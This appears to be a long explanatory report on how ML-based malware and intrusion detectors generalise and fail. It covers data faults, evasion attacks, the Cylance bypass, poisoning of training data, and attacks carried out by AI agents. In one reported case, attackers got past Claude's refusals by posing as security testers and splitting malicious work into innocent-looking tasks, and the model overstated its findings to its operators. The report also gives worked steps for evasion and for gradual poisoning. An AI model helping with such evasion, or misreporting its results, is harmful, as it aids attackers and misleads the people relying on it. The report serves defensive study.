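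Faults in the data therefore caused much of the collapse, and the 0.596 understates how well a detector can cope with an unfamiliar campaign. But the recovered score doesn't prove that a detector can catch new families. F1 pools all the flows, so large, easy attacks dominate it, and other campaigns of the same broad type often remained in training. In Zaro's tests, which also used corrected data, the detectors still missed the families left out of training.

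The 2018 collection had a subtler fault. Campos's classifiers were surprisingly good at recognising cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page. People normally identify this attack by suspicious text in a web request, but flow records contain no text. Campos suspects that the classifiers learned some quirk of how the attack tool ran on the test network, such as its timing. If so, they would probably miss the same attack from a different tool.

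Researchers also prepare the data in different ways, and some leave out whole classes of attack. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the published versions and found that researchers were in effect testing on different datasets with the same name, which makes it hard to tell whether one method beats another.

### The same attacks on another network

Leave-one-family-out tests check whether a detector can catch a kind of attack that was left out of its training data, using traffic from the same network. Cross-dataset tests train a detector on one network's traffic and test it on another's, with roughly the same kinds of attack. A company that buys a pretrained detector is, from the first day, running it on a network it wasn't trained on.

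Campos trained models on the 2017 collection and tested them on the 2018 one, which contains much the same attacks. The random forest caught 68% of attack flows, and 90% of its alerts were correct. XGBoost caught 24%. With training on 2018 and testing on 2017, the random forest caught 40%, and barely half of its alerts were correct. These tests used the uncorrected data, so the errors described above probably account for some of the drop in performance. *Evaluating the Generalization of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (Berjawi, Khatoun and Fenza, 2025) used the same two collections and also found a significant drop, though a simple neural network generalised better than the tree-based models.

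Hossain and colleagues tried a harder transfer, between UNSW-NB15 and a collection from internet-connected devices. Their random forest was 95.1% accurate when trained and tested on the first and 99.8% on the second, but less than 40% accurate when trained on either one and tested on the other. Logistic regression, a simpler method, reached 78% accuracy in one direction, but the published precision and recall imply that it did so by flagging practically every record, harmless ones included, in a test set that was about 78% attacks. By the same figures, the random forest flagged 38% of the attacks and about 62% of the harmless records, so a record it flagged was less likely to be an attack than one it did not.

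That comparison is probably harder on the detectors than real use would be. The two collections share only seven measurements, so the detectors lost most of their inputs as well as being moved to a different network. A vendor would use the same sensor everywhere, but would still have to set the threshold on each customer's own traffic.

### Ten common pitfalls

Faults like these also occur outside network data. Arp and colleagues looked for ten pitfalls in 30 machine learning papers from the four leading security conferences.

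| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not resemble what the detector will meet |
| Label inaccuracy | Some records have the wrong label |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that nobody would have in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on a by-product of how the data came about |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test data |
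| Inappropriate baseline | There is no comparison with simpler methods |
| Inappropriate measures | The chosen score hides false alarms or rare classes |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | Nobody considers how the system would fare in practice |
| Inappropriate threat model | Nobody considers an attacker who targets the model |

Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. When 49 of the papers' authors later answered a survey, all accepted that at least one of the pitfalls might affect their work.

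In one experiment, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a well-known anomaly detector for networks of small devices, with a rule that counts packets in each ten-second window and raises an alarm when the count is outside the usual range. Kitsune computes 115 measurements for each packet and feeds them to 12 autoencoders, whose output goes to one more. On a recording of the Mirai malware spreading between devices, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets and the counting rule caught 99.6%. The infection generated a lot of traffic, which made it easy to detect by counting. All the harmless traffic also seemed to stop when the infection began, which suggests that something had gone wrong in the recording. Arp and colleagues argue that a test this easy cannot justify a complicated detector. They do not claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real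 network.

In another experiment, they trained Drebin, the Android detector, on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. The web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. When both kinds of app came from Google's store, the detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. A classifier like the first one can seem able to recognise new malware when it is partly recognising which store an app came from.

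### From a held-out family to a real novelty

All the network tests above use laboratory traffic. The harmless traffic is more regular than a company's, where staff install new programs and old machines malfunction, so false-positive rates in real use are likely to be higher. The attacks come from a few tools that researchers chose and ran themselves.

Leaving an attack family out of training only approximates a new attack. The test may be too easy, because the missing attack still ran on the same test network in the same week as the training data. But it may also be too hard, since Zaro's detectors had only five other families to learn from, far fewer than a commercial product has. Canale's classifier for Windows files caught a much larger share of new malware families than most of Zaro's detectors caught of the missing ones. If real zero-days mostly lead to familiar behaviour once the attacker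 is inside, as Jibunoh and colleagues argue, they would also be easier to catch than a family left out whole. Neither 22.8% nor 76.2% is therefore a reliable estimate of the chance that a product on sale today would notice the next new attack.

The six families also provide little evidence about the kind of break-in that ends in ransomware. Four of them are floods, scans and password guessing, which are noisy and come from outside. The collection also has an Infiltration family, which is closer to an intruder working inside a network, but Zaro had to exclude it because only 36 flows were left after cleaning.

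## Evasion and poisoned training data

When set so that 1% of harmless files raise an alarm, the EMBER2024 classifier missed about 5.5% of malicious files. An organisation that received 20 malicious files at random could expect to miss about one. But attackers don't choose files at random, and one who made 50 versions of a program, each with an independent 5.5% chance of getting through, would have a 94% chance that at least one did. The attacker could then send that version to everybody.

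Versions of one program tend to get similar scores, so an attacker making blind changes would succeed less often than if the scores were unrelated, but one who learned from each failure could do much better. Malware ordinarily changes for reasons other than evading the detector, whereas a determined attacker looks for changes that lower the score. A detection rate measured on files as they arrive is therefore a poor guide to how often such an attacker would succeed.

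The standard terms come from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, and a poisoning attack interferes with a model's training. The taxonomy sorts attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a gray-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. The taxonomy treats generative models separately because an attacker can plant instructions in the text they read.

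### The smallest change that crosses the line

Suppose a detector measures two things about a program. One is c, the number of calls it makes to risky Windows functions, in tens. The other is t, the number of pieces of text in it that are typical of ordinary software, in hundreds. The detector raises an alert when this score is above zero:

score = 3c − 4t − 4

A malicious program with 60 risky calls and 100 pieces of ordinary text scores 18 − 4 − 4 = 10. On a graph of c against t, the points with a score of zero form a straight line, and the shortest way to a line is at right angles to it. The distance is the score divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

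10 / √(3² + 4²) = 2

The shortest step to the line changes each measurement in proportion to its weight. Here it lowers c by 1.2 and raises t by 1.6, which means 12 fewer risky calls and 160 more pieces of text. The attacker may be unable to remove any calls, because the malware needs them to work, but can still reach the line by adding 250 pieces of text instead.

| Program | Risky calls | Ordinary text | Score |
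|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| After the shortest change | 48 | 260 | 0 |
| After adding text only | 60 | 350 | 0 |
| A harmless program | 70 | 600 | −7 |

Real detectors can have thousands of features, so an attacker can change many of them slightly. If 100 adjustable features each had a weight of 4, lowering each by 0.025 would take the score from 10 to zero. Neural networks and decision trees don't separate classes with a single straight line, but a white-box attacker can still search for the small change that lowers the score most. A black-box attacker can train a substitute model on similar data and search there instead. Changes that work against the substitute often work against the real detector too, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries.

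### Changing the numbers and changing the program

Researchers developed many of these methods on images, where almost any small change to the pixels gives another valid image. Small changes to software are more likely to break it. A detector turns a program into a list of numbers, and an attacker cannot simply reverse this process, because many programs give the same list and some lists match no working program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore separate attacks in "feature space", which alter the list, from attacks in "problem space", which alter the program.

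"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" sets out four conditions for evading a detector by altering the program itself. The attacker must have a way to make the change. The altered program must still do what the original did, and it must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive any cleaning the defender does before running the detector, such as removing code that never runs.

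Many laboratory attacks fail at least one of these conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning over six years. Roughly 40 concerned malware, and many of those changed only feature values without producing real programs. Others produced real programs, but the results had weaknesses. One method added permissions that an Android app never used, which a simple check could find and remove. Another left traces that ordinary tools could easily detect, and a third may have broken the malware, since many of its altered apps failed.

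Even a valid change can affect other features. In the example above, suppose the attacker can add ordinary text only by adding working code, and each 100 pieces of text bring ten more risky calls. The text lowers the score by 4 but the calls raise it by 3, so the attacker needs 1,000 pieces of text instead of 250. The attacker in Zaro's network test faced a different restriction and could control only some of the measurements.

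These constraints make evasion harder but don't prevent it. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones and evaded both Drebin, the Android classifier that did badly on newer apps, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened. Modifying each app took a few minutes on average.

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how well such an attack works when the attacker knows little about the detector. Their program learned which pieces of harmless code to add by practising on a substitute detector. It then had 20 attempts per app against the real detector, which returned only "malicious" or "harmless". Across seven Android detectors and 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, it succeeded on 78.8% of the malicious apps that the detectors had originally caught. Choosing additions at random from the same collection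 succeeded on 59.4%, so most of the success came from the detectors' sensitivity to added code, and much less from learning which code to add. McFadden and colleagues calculated how each addition would change the features instead of testing every finished app, so the figure is a little less certain than one from tests on running programs.

Attackers can also disguise existing malicious code. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tests detectors on packages, the bundles of code that programmers download from public libraries. The best detector caught 95% of malicious packages with a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 24% after the researchers obfuscated them by rewriting the code to hide its purpose.

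### The Cylance bypass

The best-known evasion of a commercial product exploited a feature much like the ordinary text in the example. The product was CylancePROTECT, an antivirus program built around a neural network, whose maker claimed that AI "can truly predict attacks by weeks, months, or even years ahead" (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*). In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed how to get most malware past it.

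Researchers found that Cylance's malware detector gave much safer scores to files resembling a popular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps because the detector kept raising false alarms on them. Copying text from the game into a malicious file had the same effect, although the malware itself did not change. On a scale from −1,000 (least safe) to +1,000 (safest), one malicious tool's score rose from −852 to +999.

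Evading a signature usually means changing one malicious file at a time, but a single weakness in Cylance's model let almost any malicious file evade detection. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that Skylight's method worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. Ashkenazy said the whole project took about a week.

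Cylance acknowledged the flaw but denied that the bypass was universal. It said the method misled the model only "in limited circumstances" and succeeded 50% of the time in its own tests. Within three days it had a fix that added checks for tampering, changed the model so that a few features could no longer dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice about the flaw, argues that the disputed success rate is unimportant because an attacker would need little effort at either rate. The center expected the fix to stop this particular bypass but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for others.

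Loeb criticised Skylight for publishing without warning Cylance first. That may have put customers at risk for a few days, but it doesn't affect whether the method worked, and Cylance's own figure confirms that it did.

### Commercial products since 2019

Newer tests suggest that the leading products are much harder to evade than research classifiers. *PhantomCall* (2026) used antivirus engines installed on 24 April 2026 to scan 5,029 malicious files that had been altered to evade two research classifiers. Each of the three commercial engines missed between 14% and 18% of the files. The alterations added to the malware but left all its original code and text in place, so signatures and other checks still had something to match.

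Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used five published tools to alter tens of thousands of malicious Windows files. In one of their two collections, 98.4% of the files that the 2018 EMBER classifier caught before alteration escaped it afterwards. Most of the ten leading antivirus products they checked resisted fairly well, but some of the others among the 70 on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. Files optimised to evade EMBER were not very effective against the leading products.

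Evasion rates depend heavily on the tool and the product. Košťál and Jureček cite one tool whose altered files got past commercial products 2.3% of the time on average, and another whose developers reported success rates of 93% and 99% against two commercial products. Košťál and Jureček did not check that their own altered files still ran, so some that escaped detection may be broken programs, which would fail Pierazzi and colleagues' second condition. A product's VirusTotal version may also lack protections that customers have, such as running a file in the cloud to see what it does.

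An attacker can sometimes evade a malware detector by fooling a system that runs before it. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's type and send it to a suitable scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) had white-box access to this network because Google had published the same model that Gmail was running. Changing just 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types, and the files still worked. With Google's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail from one of their own accounts to another. This took more than fooling Magika, because they also had to get past Gmail's other checks on file type and chose a PDF that popular antivirus products already missed.

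Criminals seem to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. About 100 were evasion attempts, which used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images and showed no sign of mathematical optimisation. The sample excluded pages that the detector had confidently classified as safe, so the study cannot show how many attempts succeeded outright.

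### What hardening costs

Adversarial training is the most widely tested defence. The defender makes altered attacks, labels them as malicious and adds them to the training data. In the two-feature example, this would make the detector give less weight to ordinary text.

McFadden and colleagues did this in 15 rounds. In each round they trained a new attacker against the current detector and added every altered app it produced to the training data. The finished detectors held two kinds of attacker below 17% success, even though both had full access to the model. Detectors hardened against an older attack instead were more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection also shrank when attackers could make kinds of changes that the detectors had not been trained on, the same limit that Zaro found between altered attacks and new families.

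Hardening can lower accuracy on ordinary files. When Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training on Magika, accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97%, which tripled the number of mistakes. That matters for a service that scans billions of emails. Taking the training further reduced accuracy to below 90%. But in *One Detector Fits All*, adversarial training left ordinary detection of malicious packages about the same, or one percentage point better. Generating the altered attacks also takes a lot of computing.

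Gmail now uses a different defence, developed by Nasr and colleagues, which depends on the attacker not having the exact production model. Retraining Magika from a different random start was not enough, because attacks prepared on one copy and limited to ten bytes still misled another copy 35% of the time, and attackers who trained several copies succeeded more often. With the defence that Google adopted, a well-resourced attacker needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues aim only to make Magika no longer the easiest part of the system to attack, and do not claim to have solved the problem.

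Another approach is to rely on features that are hard for an attacker to change. If adding material never lowers a detector's score, an attacker cannot escape detection by adding harmless-looking content. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that detectors with a guarantee against evasion can take this form, with a preparatory step followed by a function whose output never falls as its inputs rise. Its experiments showed a trade-off between robustness and detection. In the earlier example, a detector that cannot lower its score for ordinary text must judge by the number of risky calls alone, so if it flags the malware with 60 calls, it must also flag the harmless program with 70.

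Layered detection avoids relying on one model. After the Cylance case, Ashkenazy and Zini recommended using machine learning mainly for unknown files and checking its verdicts with older methods, and the CERT Coordination Center gave similar advice. Vendors then have to maintain several systems, and they lose the low resource use and infrequent updates that had made a pure AI product attractive. The layers' false alarms also add up. Two detectors that each flag a different 0.1% of harmless files would together flag 0.2%, or 20 files a day at the organisation that receives 10,000 unfamiliar files daily. Gmail's case shows that the part connecting the layers can also be a weak point.

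Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, can undo some of this work. McFadden and colleagues found that updating a hardened detector with newly labelled apps restored its accuracy on new malware but weakened its resistance to evasion. Adding one round of adversarial training to each update preserved both, so the defender has to keep hardening the detector for as long as it is in use.

### Poisoned sample feeds

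Retraining also lets attackers influence the detector. Antivirus companies and researchers collect new files from shared services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file, and label many of them automatically. Vassilev and colleagues define "clean-label poisoning" as an attack in which the attacker controls some of the training examples but not their labels, and they give malware classification as a realistic example.

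Poisoning attacks also differ in their aims. Availability poisoning makes the whole model less accurate. In an early demonstration, researchers added long runs of ordinary words to spam, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate email. Targeted poisoning changes how the model classifies a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to misclassify any input that contains a particular pattern, which the attacker later includes in real attacks.

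There are few documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory, because an attacker needs some control over the training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a sharing platform, which led VirusTotal to misclassify that family. Attackers also sent millions of emails in several large attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Both systems learned continuously from the data they received.

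Košťál and Jureček measured how little poisoned training data it takes to degrade a malware classifier. They trained boosted trees on the EMBER features of known malicious and harmless files, then added altered malicious files to the training data. In their scenario, an automatic labeller labels the new files and wrongly marks some of the altered ones as harmless. They varied both the share of altered files in the training data and the share of altered files that were mislabelled.

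Before poisoning, the classifier missed 26.1% of altered malicious files in a separate test set. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary test files was 0.996 both times. The usual checks would not have revealed the problem in the updated classifier, because the ordinary test set contained no altered files.

The same altered files strengthened the classifier when none or only a tenth of them were mislabelled, and fewer escaped it than before. The harm began when about a fifth had the wrong label. In a second, more varied collection, it took slightly more mislabelling to harm the classifier, but 72.9% of altered files already escaped it without any poisoning. The jump to 92.8% comes from the less varied collection, which has only 17 malware families, and Košťál and Jureček think the classifier had overfitted to them. The figures would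 probably differ for a commercial product trained on far more varied data.

Stricter labelling is the obvious defence. Under EMBER2024's labelling rule, an altered file would count as harmless only if every antivirus product still missed it about three months later. But waiting for labels makes drift worse.

Another defence is to examine the training data before using it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy. That should work against availability poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy. It would probably miss the poison in Košťál and Jureček's experiment, since ordinary accuracy never fell. To catch that poison, the defender would have to include altered files in the test set and guess how attackers might alter them. Backdoors are even harder to find, and some techniques that remove them from image data have failed on malware.

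### Slow shifts in normal activity

An attacker can poison an anomaly detector that retrains on recent activity without falsifying any labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors in industrial plants, which operators retrain regularly because sensor readings drift as equipment ages. An attacker who feeds in false readings during retraining can make the detector accept the same readings during a later attack.

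An attacker can poison a detector's training data gradually. Suppose a machine sends about 200 MB a day, with a standard deviation of 30 MB. Each month the detector recalculates the average from the month before, and it raises an alert when a day's traffic is more than 90 MB above that average. A thief steals 20 MB a day in the first month, 40 MB in the second, and so on. Because the detector's average rises with the theft, the machine's average traffic is never more than about 20 MB above it, and the chance of an alert stays at about 1% a day. After ten months the thief is taking 200 MB a day, as much as the machine's entire legitimate traffic, and has set off about three alerts.

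A detector that kept the original average would detect the theft much sooner. By the fifth month, with the thief taking 100 MB a day, it would raise an alert on about 63% of days. But if business growth increased the machine's legitimate traffic to 250 MB a day, the detector would raise false alarms on about 9% of days, up from 0.13%.

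## Attacks carried out by AI agents

In the 2023 ransomware case, human attackers took over from the automated malware on day 33 and completed the attack. An AI agent can now do much of those attackers' work. An agent is a language model that a program connects to tools, such as a command line or web browser. The model receives the result of each action before it chooses the next.

Hosking (2026) argues in *AIは新たな攻撃手法を生み出したのではなく“待ち時間”をなくしただけ* (roughly, "AI has not produced new attack methods, only removed the waiting time") that AI has mainly changed the pace of attacks. Hosking also complains that most commentary confuses what a model can do in a laboratory with what attackers do at scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) took a similar view in February, describing productivity gains in reconnaissance, tricking people and writing malware.

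One view is that attacks run by AI agents are new only in speed or scale, so a detector that recognises a step taken by a person should also recognise it when an agent takes it. Recorded cases support this view for most steps of most attacks. The support is weaker for the flaws that attackers use to get in, because AI models have begun to find them. Agents have also made it much easier to produce variants of an attack.

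### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

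The human operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. After that, they mainly approved steps such as the first use of an exploit, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, the model spent two to six hours on a database and the person spent five to twenty minutes.

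Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. The pace peaked at several operations a second, which is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands, but weaker evidence for the exact share.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to carry out cyberattacks. The attackers got around this by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, and by giving the model tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Detectors that score one record at a time can likewise miss an attack made up of steps that each look legitimate.

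Claude often overstated its results. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group used mostly old methods. It relied on open-source network scanners, password crackers and similar tools, and wrote its own code to connect them to the model. People who write behaviour rules already know these tools, so the campaign fits Hosking's description well.

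Anthropic's report is much less informative about whether detectors can catch an agent. Anthropic found the campaign in its own records of how customers used the model, which victims do not collect, after the sustained activity set off its detection. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying the affected organisations, but it does not report whether any target had already noticed an intruder. If the group had run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines, no defender would have had those records.

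### Agents inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account of an intrusion in July 2026. An autonomous system of agents broke into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters of servers over a weekend, reaching a limited set of internal datasets. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they took 17,600 actions over four and a half days. When it disclosed the attack, Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on.

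The attack started from a dataset, which is fairly new, but its later steps were ordinary. The security company Elastic calls the path familiar and says its existing behaviour rules already cover such activity. However, Elastic sells those rules and matched them to the attack only after it knew each step. The rules may also match harmless work by administrators, so the match alone does not show that anyone would have picked out the right alerts in time.

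Hugging Face's anomaly detection, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the attack. The company credits the correlation of several signals, and Axelsson's arithmetic gives a reason to combine signals in this way. A list of known bad addresses would have been much less useful, since the agents worked from short-lived machines and received their instructions through public services. They also left decoy activity, which the investigators had to separate from the real damage.

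Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes another attacker, who used AI to build and test tools for getting past endpoint software. The attacker was exposed because the test computer had registered as an endpoint in a customer's account, and the malicious files in its test folder set off alerts. Sophos found that AI had sped up the building and testing but that people still directed the work.

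Both cases are on record because a detector caught the attack. They show that agents can be noisy enough to detect, but not how many agents went unnoticed.

### Malware rebuilt on demand and theft in hours

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents them as notable cases, not typical ones. In one, a group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group behind the SolarWinds attack. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the file until nothing flagged it, then staged the new version for use.

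Each rebuilt file is a variant. Malware developers have long altered their files until nothing flagged them, but a person had to do the work. Anthropic argues that each new signature used to make more work for attackers and that agents now shift that work back to defenders, though it adds "at least in theory". It gives no figure for how often the rebuilt files got past the products on victims' machines.

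Rebuilding a malware file also does not remove evidence stored elsewhere. The same group gained much of its access by abusing genuine sign-in procedures, registered its own devices on victims' accounts and exported whole mailboxes. Those actions leave records in identity and email systems, and detecting them there does not depend on the malware's hash.

Intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, show how AI agents can speed up attacks. Most of the intrusions began with compromised credentials. At one software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another intrusion, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third, they collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly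 all the work.

Such speed no longer implies a skilled attacker. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate their tools, not in technical skill.

### Exploits built with AI

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

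Google's confidence rests partly on the exploit's code, which had many explanatory notes, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a logic error, a trust assumption that the programmer had written into the software. Conventional scanners tend to miss such errors, and language models are good at spotting them.

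Anthropic describes a clearer case of real use. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacker with political aims used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid password on at least four victims' sites. On another target, the hacker installed a web shell, the kind of backdoor that intruders placed on Exchange servers in 2021.

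A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates automated the search for software flaws. Its agents examined the software of network appliances and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Other agents found several unknown flaws in a major endpoint security product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. Anthropic reports that the group tried to exploit government appliances, but does not report that these flaws gave it access to any of them.

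These cases count against the claim that AI has changed only the pace of attacks, since an unknown flaw is something new. But they also fit Jibunoh and colleagues' finding that attacks using earlier zero-days often behaved in familiar ways after entry. If models make unknown flaws more common, detectors will have to rely more often on what happens after entry.

Attackers can also start from flaws that are already public. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google uncovered an AI framework that analyses security patches and generates exploits. Google does not count a patched flaw as a zero-day, but the exploit still works on unpatched machines, and automation gives their owners less time to install the patch.

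### Malware that calls a model while it runs

In the cases above, the model worked on the attacker's side and the malware was an ordinary program. Google has also found malware that sends requests to a language model from the victim's device. PROMPTFLUX uses Google's Gemini models to generate code, and HONESTCUE uses them to generate scripts that help it avoid detection. Much of this malware is still experimental.

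Malware that requests its malicious code from a model at run time hides that code from any tool that inspects the file beforehand. A signature for the code has nothing to match, and a classifier like the EMBER trees can score only the program that makes the request. The model can also return different code for the same request, so a signature from one victim's copy may not match the next victim's.

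PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, sends a Gemini model a description of the buttons and text on the phone's screen, and the model returns the taps and swipes to make. Its operators can supply the goal separately, so an analyst who has only the file might not know what it will do.

Malware that uses an AI model run by someone else has to connect to that service, which leaves a record on the network. The service's owner can also cut off access, as Google did when it disabled the assets linked to the PROMPTSPY malware. PROMPTSPY's instructions to the model are written into its code, which gives defenders fixed text to search for.

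These weaknesses are of limited use to defenders. PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its Gemini keys from their control server, so disabling one key does not end the infection. Many harmless apps contact the same service, so the connection alone is poor evidence of infection. Behaviour that has to happen on the device, such as reading other apps' screens and pressing their buttons, is probably more reliable evidence.

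Attackers also use models to pad malware before they release it. Google found that LONGSTREAM, which suspected Russian groups have used against Ukrainian organisations, contains 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting. Their only purpose is to make the program look ordinary, much as text from a video game did for malware in the Cylance bypass. In a related program, CANFAIL, the model left comments identifying the unused blocks of code.

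### A hardened network with nobody watching

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into and move through without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

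In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company network whose design had passed a security review, with no intentionally planted way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI tested three OpenAI models with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off.

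| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve runs succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, which made the test somewhat easier.

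AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. This is the best evidence that agents can do more than repeat known methods quickly. AISI considers its results for both Astra models consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber capability, which OpenAI defines partly as the ability to carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from only a high-level goal. These were laboratory runs without the safeguards that public users face, so Hosking's distinction still applies.

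Zero Energy had no active defenders to read alerts, disconnect machines or reset passwords, so the results measure how well agents can break in but not whether they can avoid detection. AISI has acknowledged that its earlier ranges also lacked defensive tools and did not penalize agents for setting off alerts. In a company with a working SOC, 15 hours could be long enough for someone to stop the attack if a detector flagged it and an analyst read the alert.

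Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to measuring detection, with 22 short tasks in network attack, vulnerability research and evasion. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, so it left at most two evasion tasks unsolved. But solving a short evasion task once in several attempts doesn't show that an agent could cross a monitored network in a single attempt, where one mistake can end the intrusion. A more useful test would put agents on a network with ordinary staff traffic and commercial detectors, and report the share of intrusions that raised an alert, the time to the first alert, and the number of false alarms over the same period.

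### What speed does to a detector

An agent that works fast leaves more evidence per hour. The Hugging Face agents averaged one action every 22 seconds, day and night. If such agents attacked the example organisation that records 10 million events a day, and each action left one record, there would be about 3,900 malicious events a day instead of 100, and the detector's precision would rise from 0.09% to about 3.4%. Many of the real alerts would concern the same few machines and accounts, which would make them easier to pool. A rule triggered by several network-listing commands on one machine within a short time would also be more likely to fire.

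But some evidence takes time to build up. The IcedID malware contacted its server every ten minutes, or about 4,000 times over 28 days. In a three-hour intrusion, it would have done so 18 times.

The larger difficulty is responding in time. If the crucial alert came one hour into a three-hour attack and waited two hours in a queue, the analyst would open it as the attacker finished. After the July intrusion, which ran through a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

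A company could remove the delay by letting software lock accounts or disconnect machines without human approval, but every false alarm would then interrupt somebody's work. At a precision of 3.4%, about 97 of every 100 automatic blocks would hit harmless activity. Automatic response is therefore practical only for the few alerts that are almost always right, or for actions so mild that a mistake does little harm, such as asking a user to log in again.

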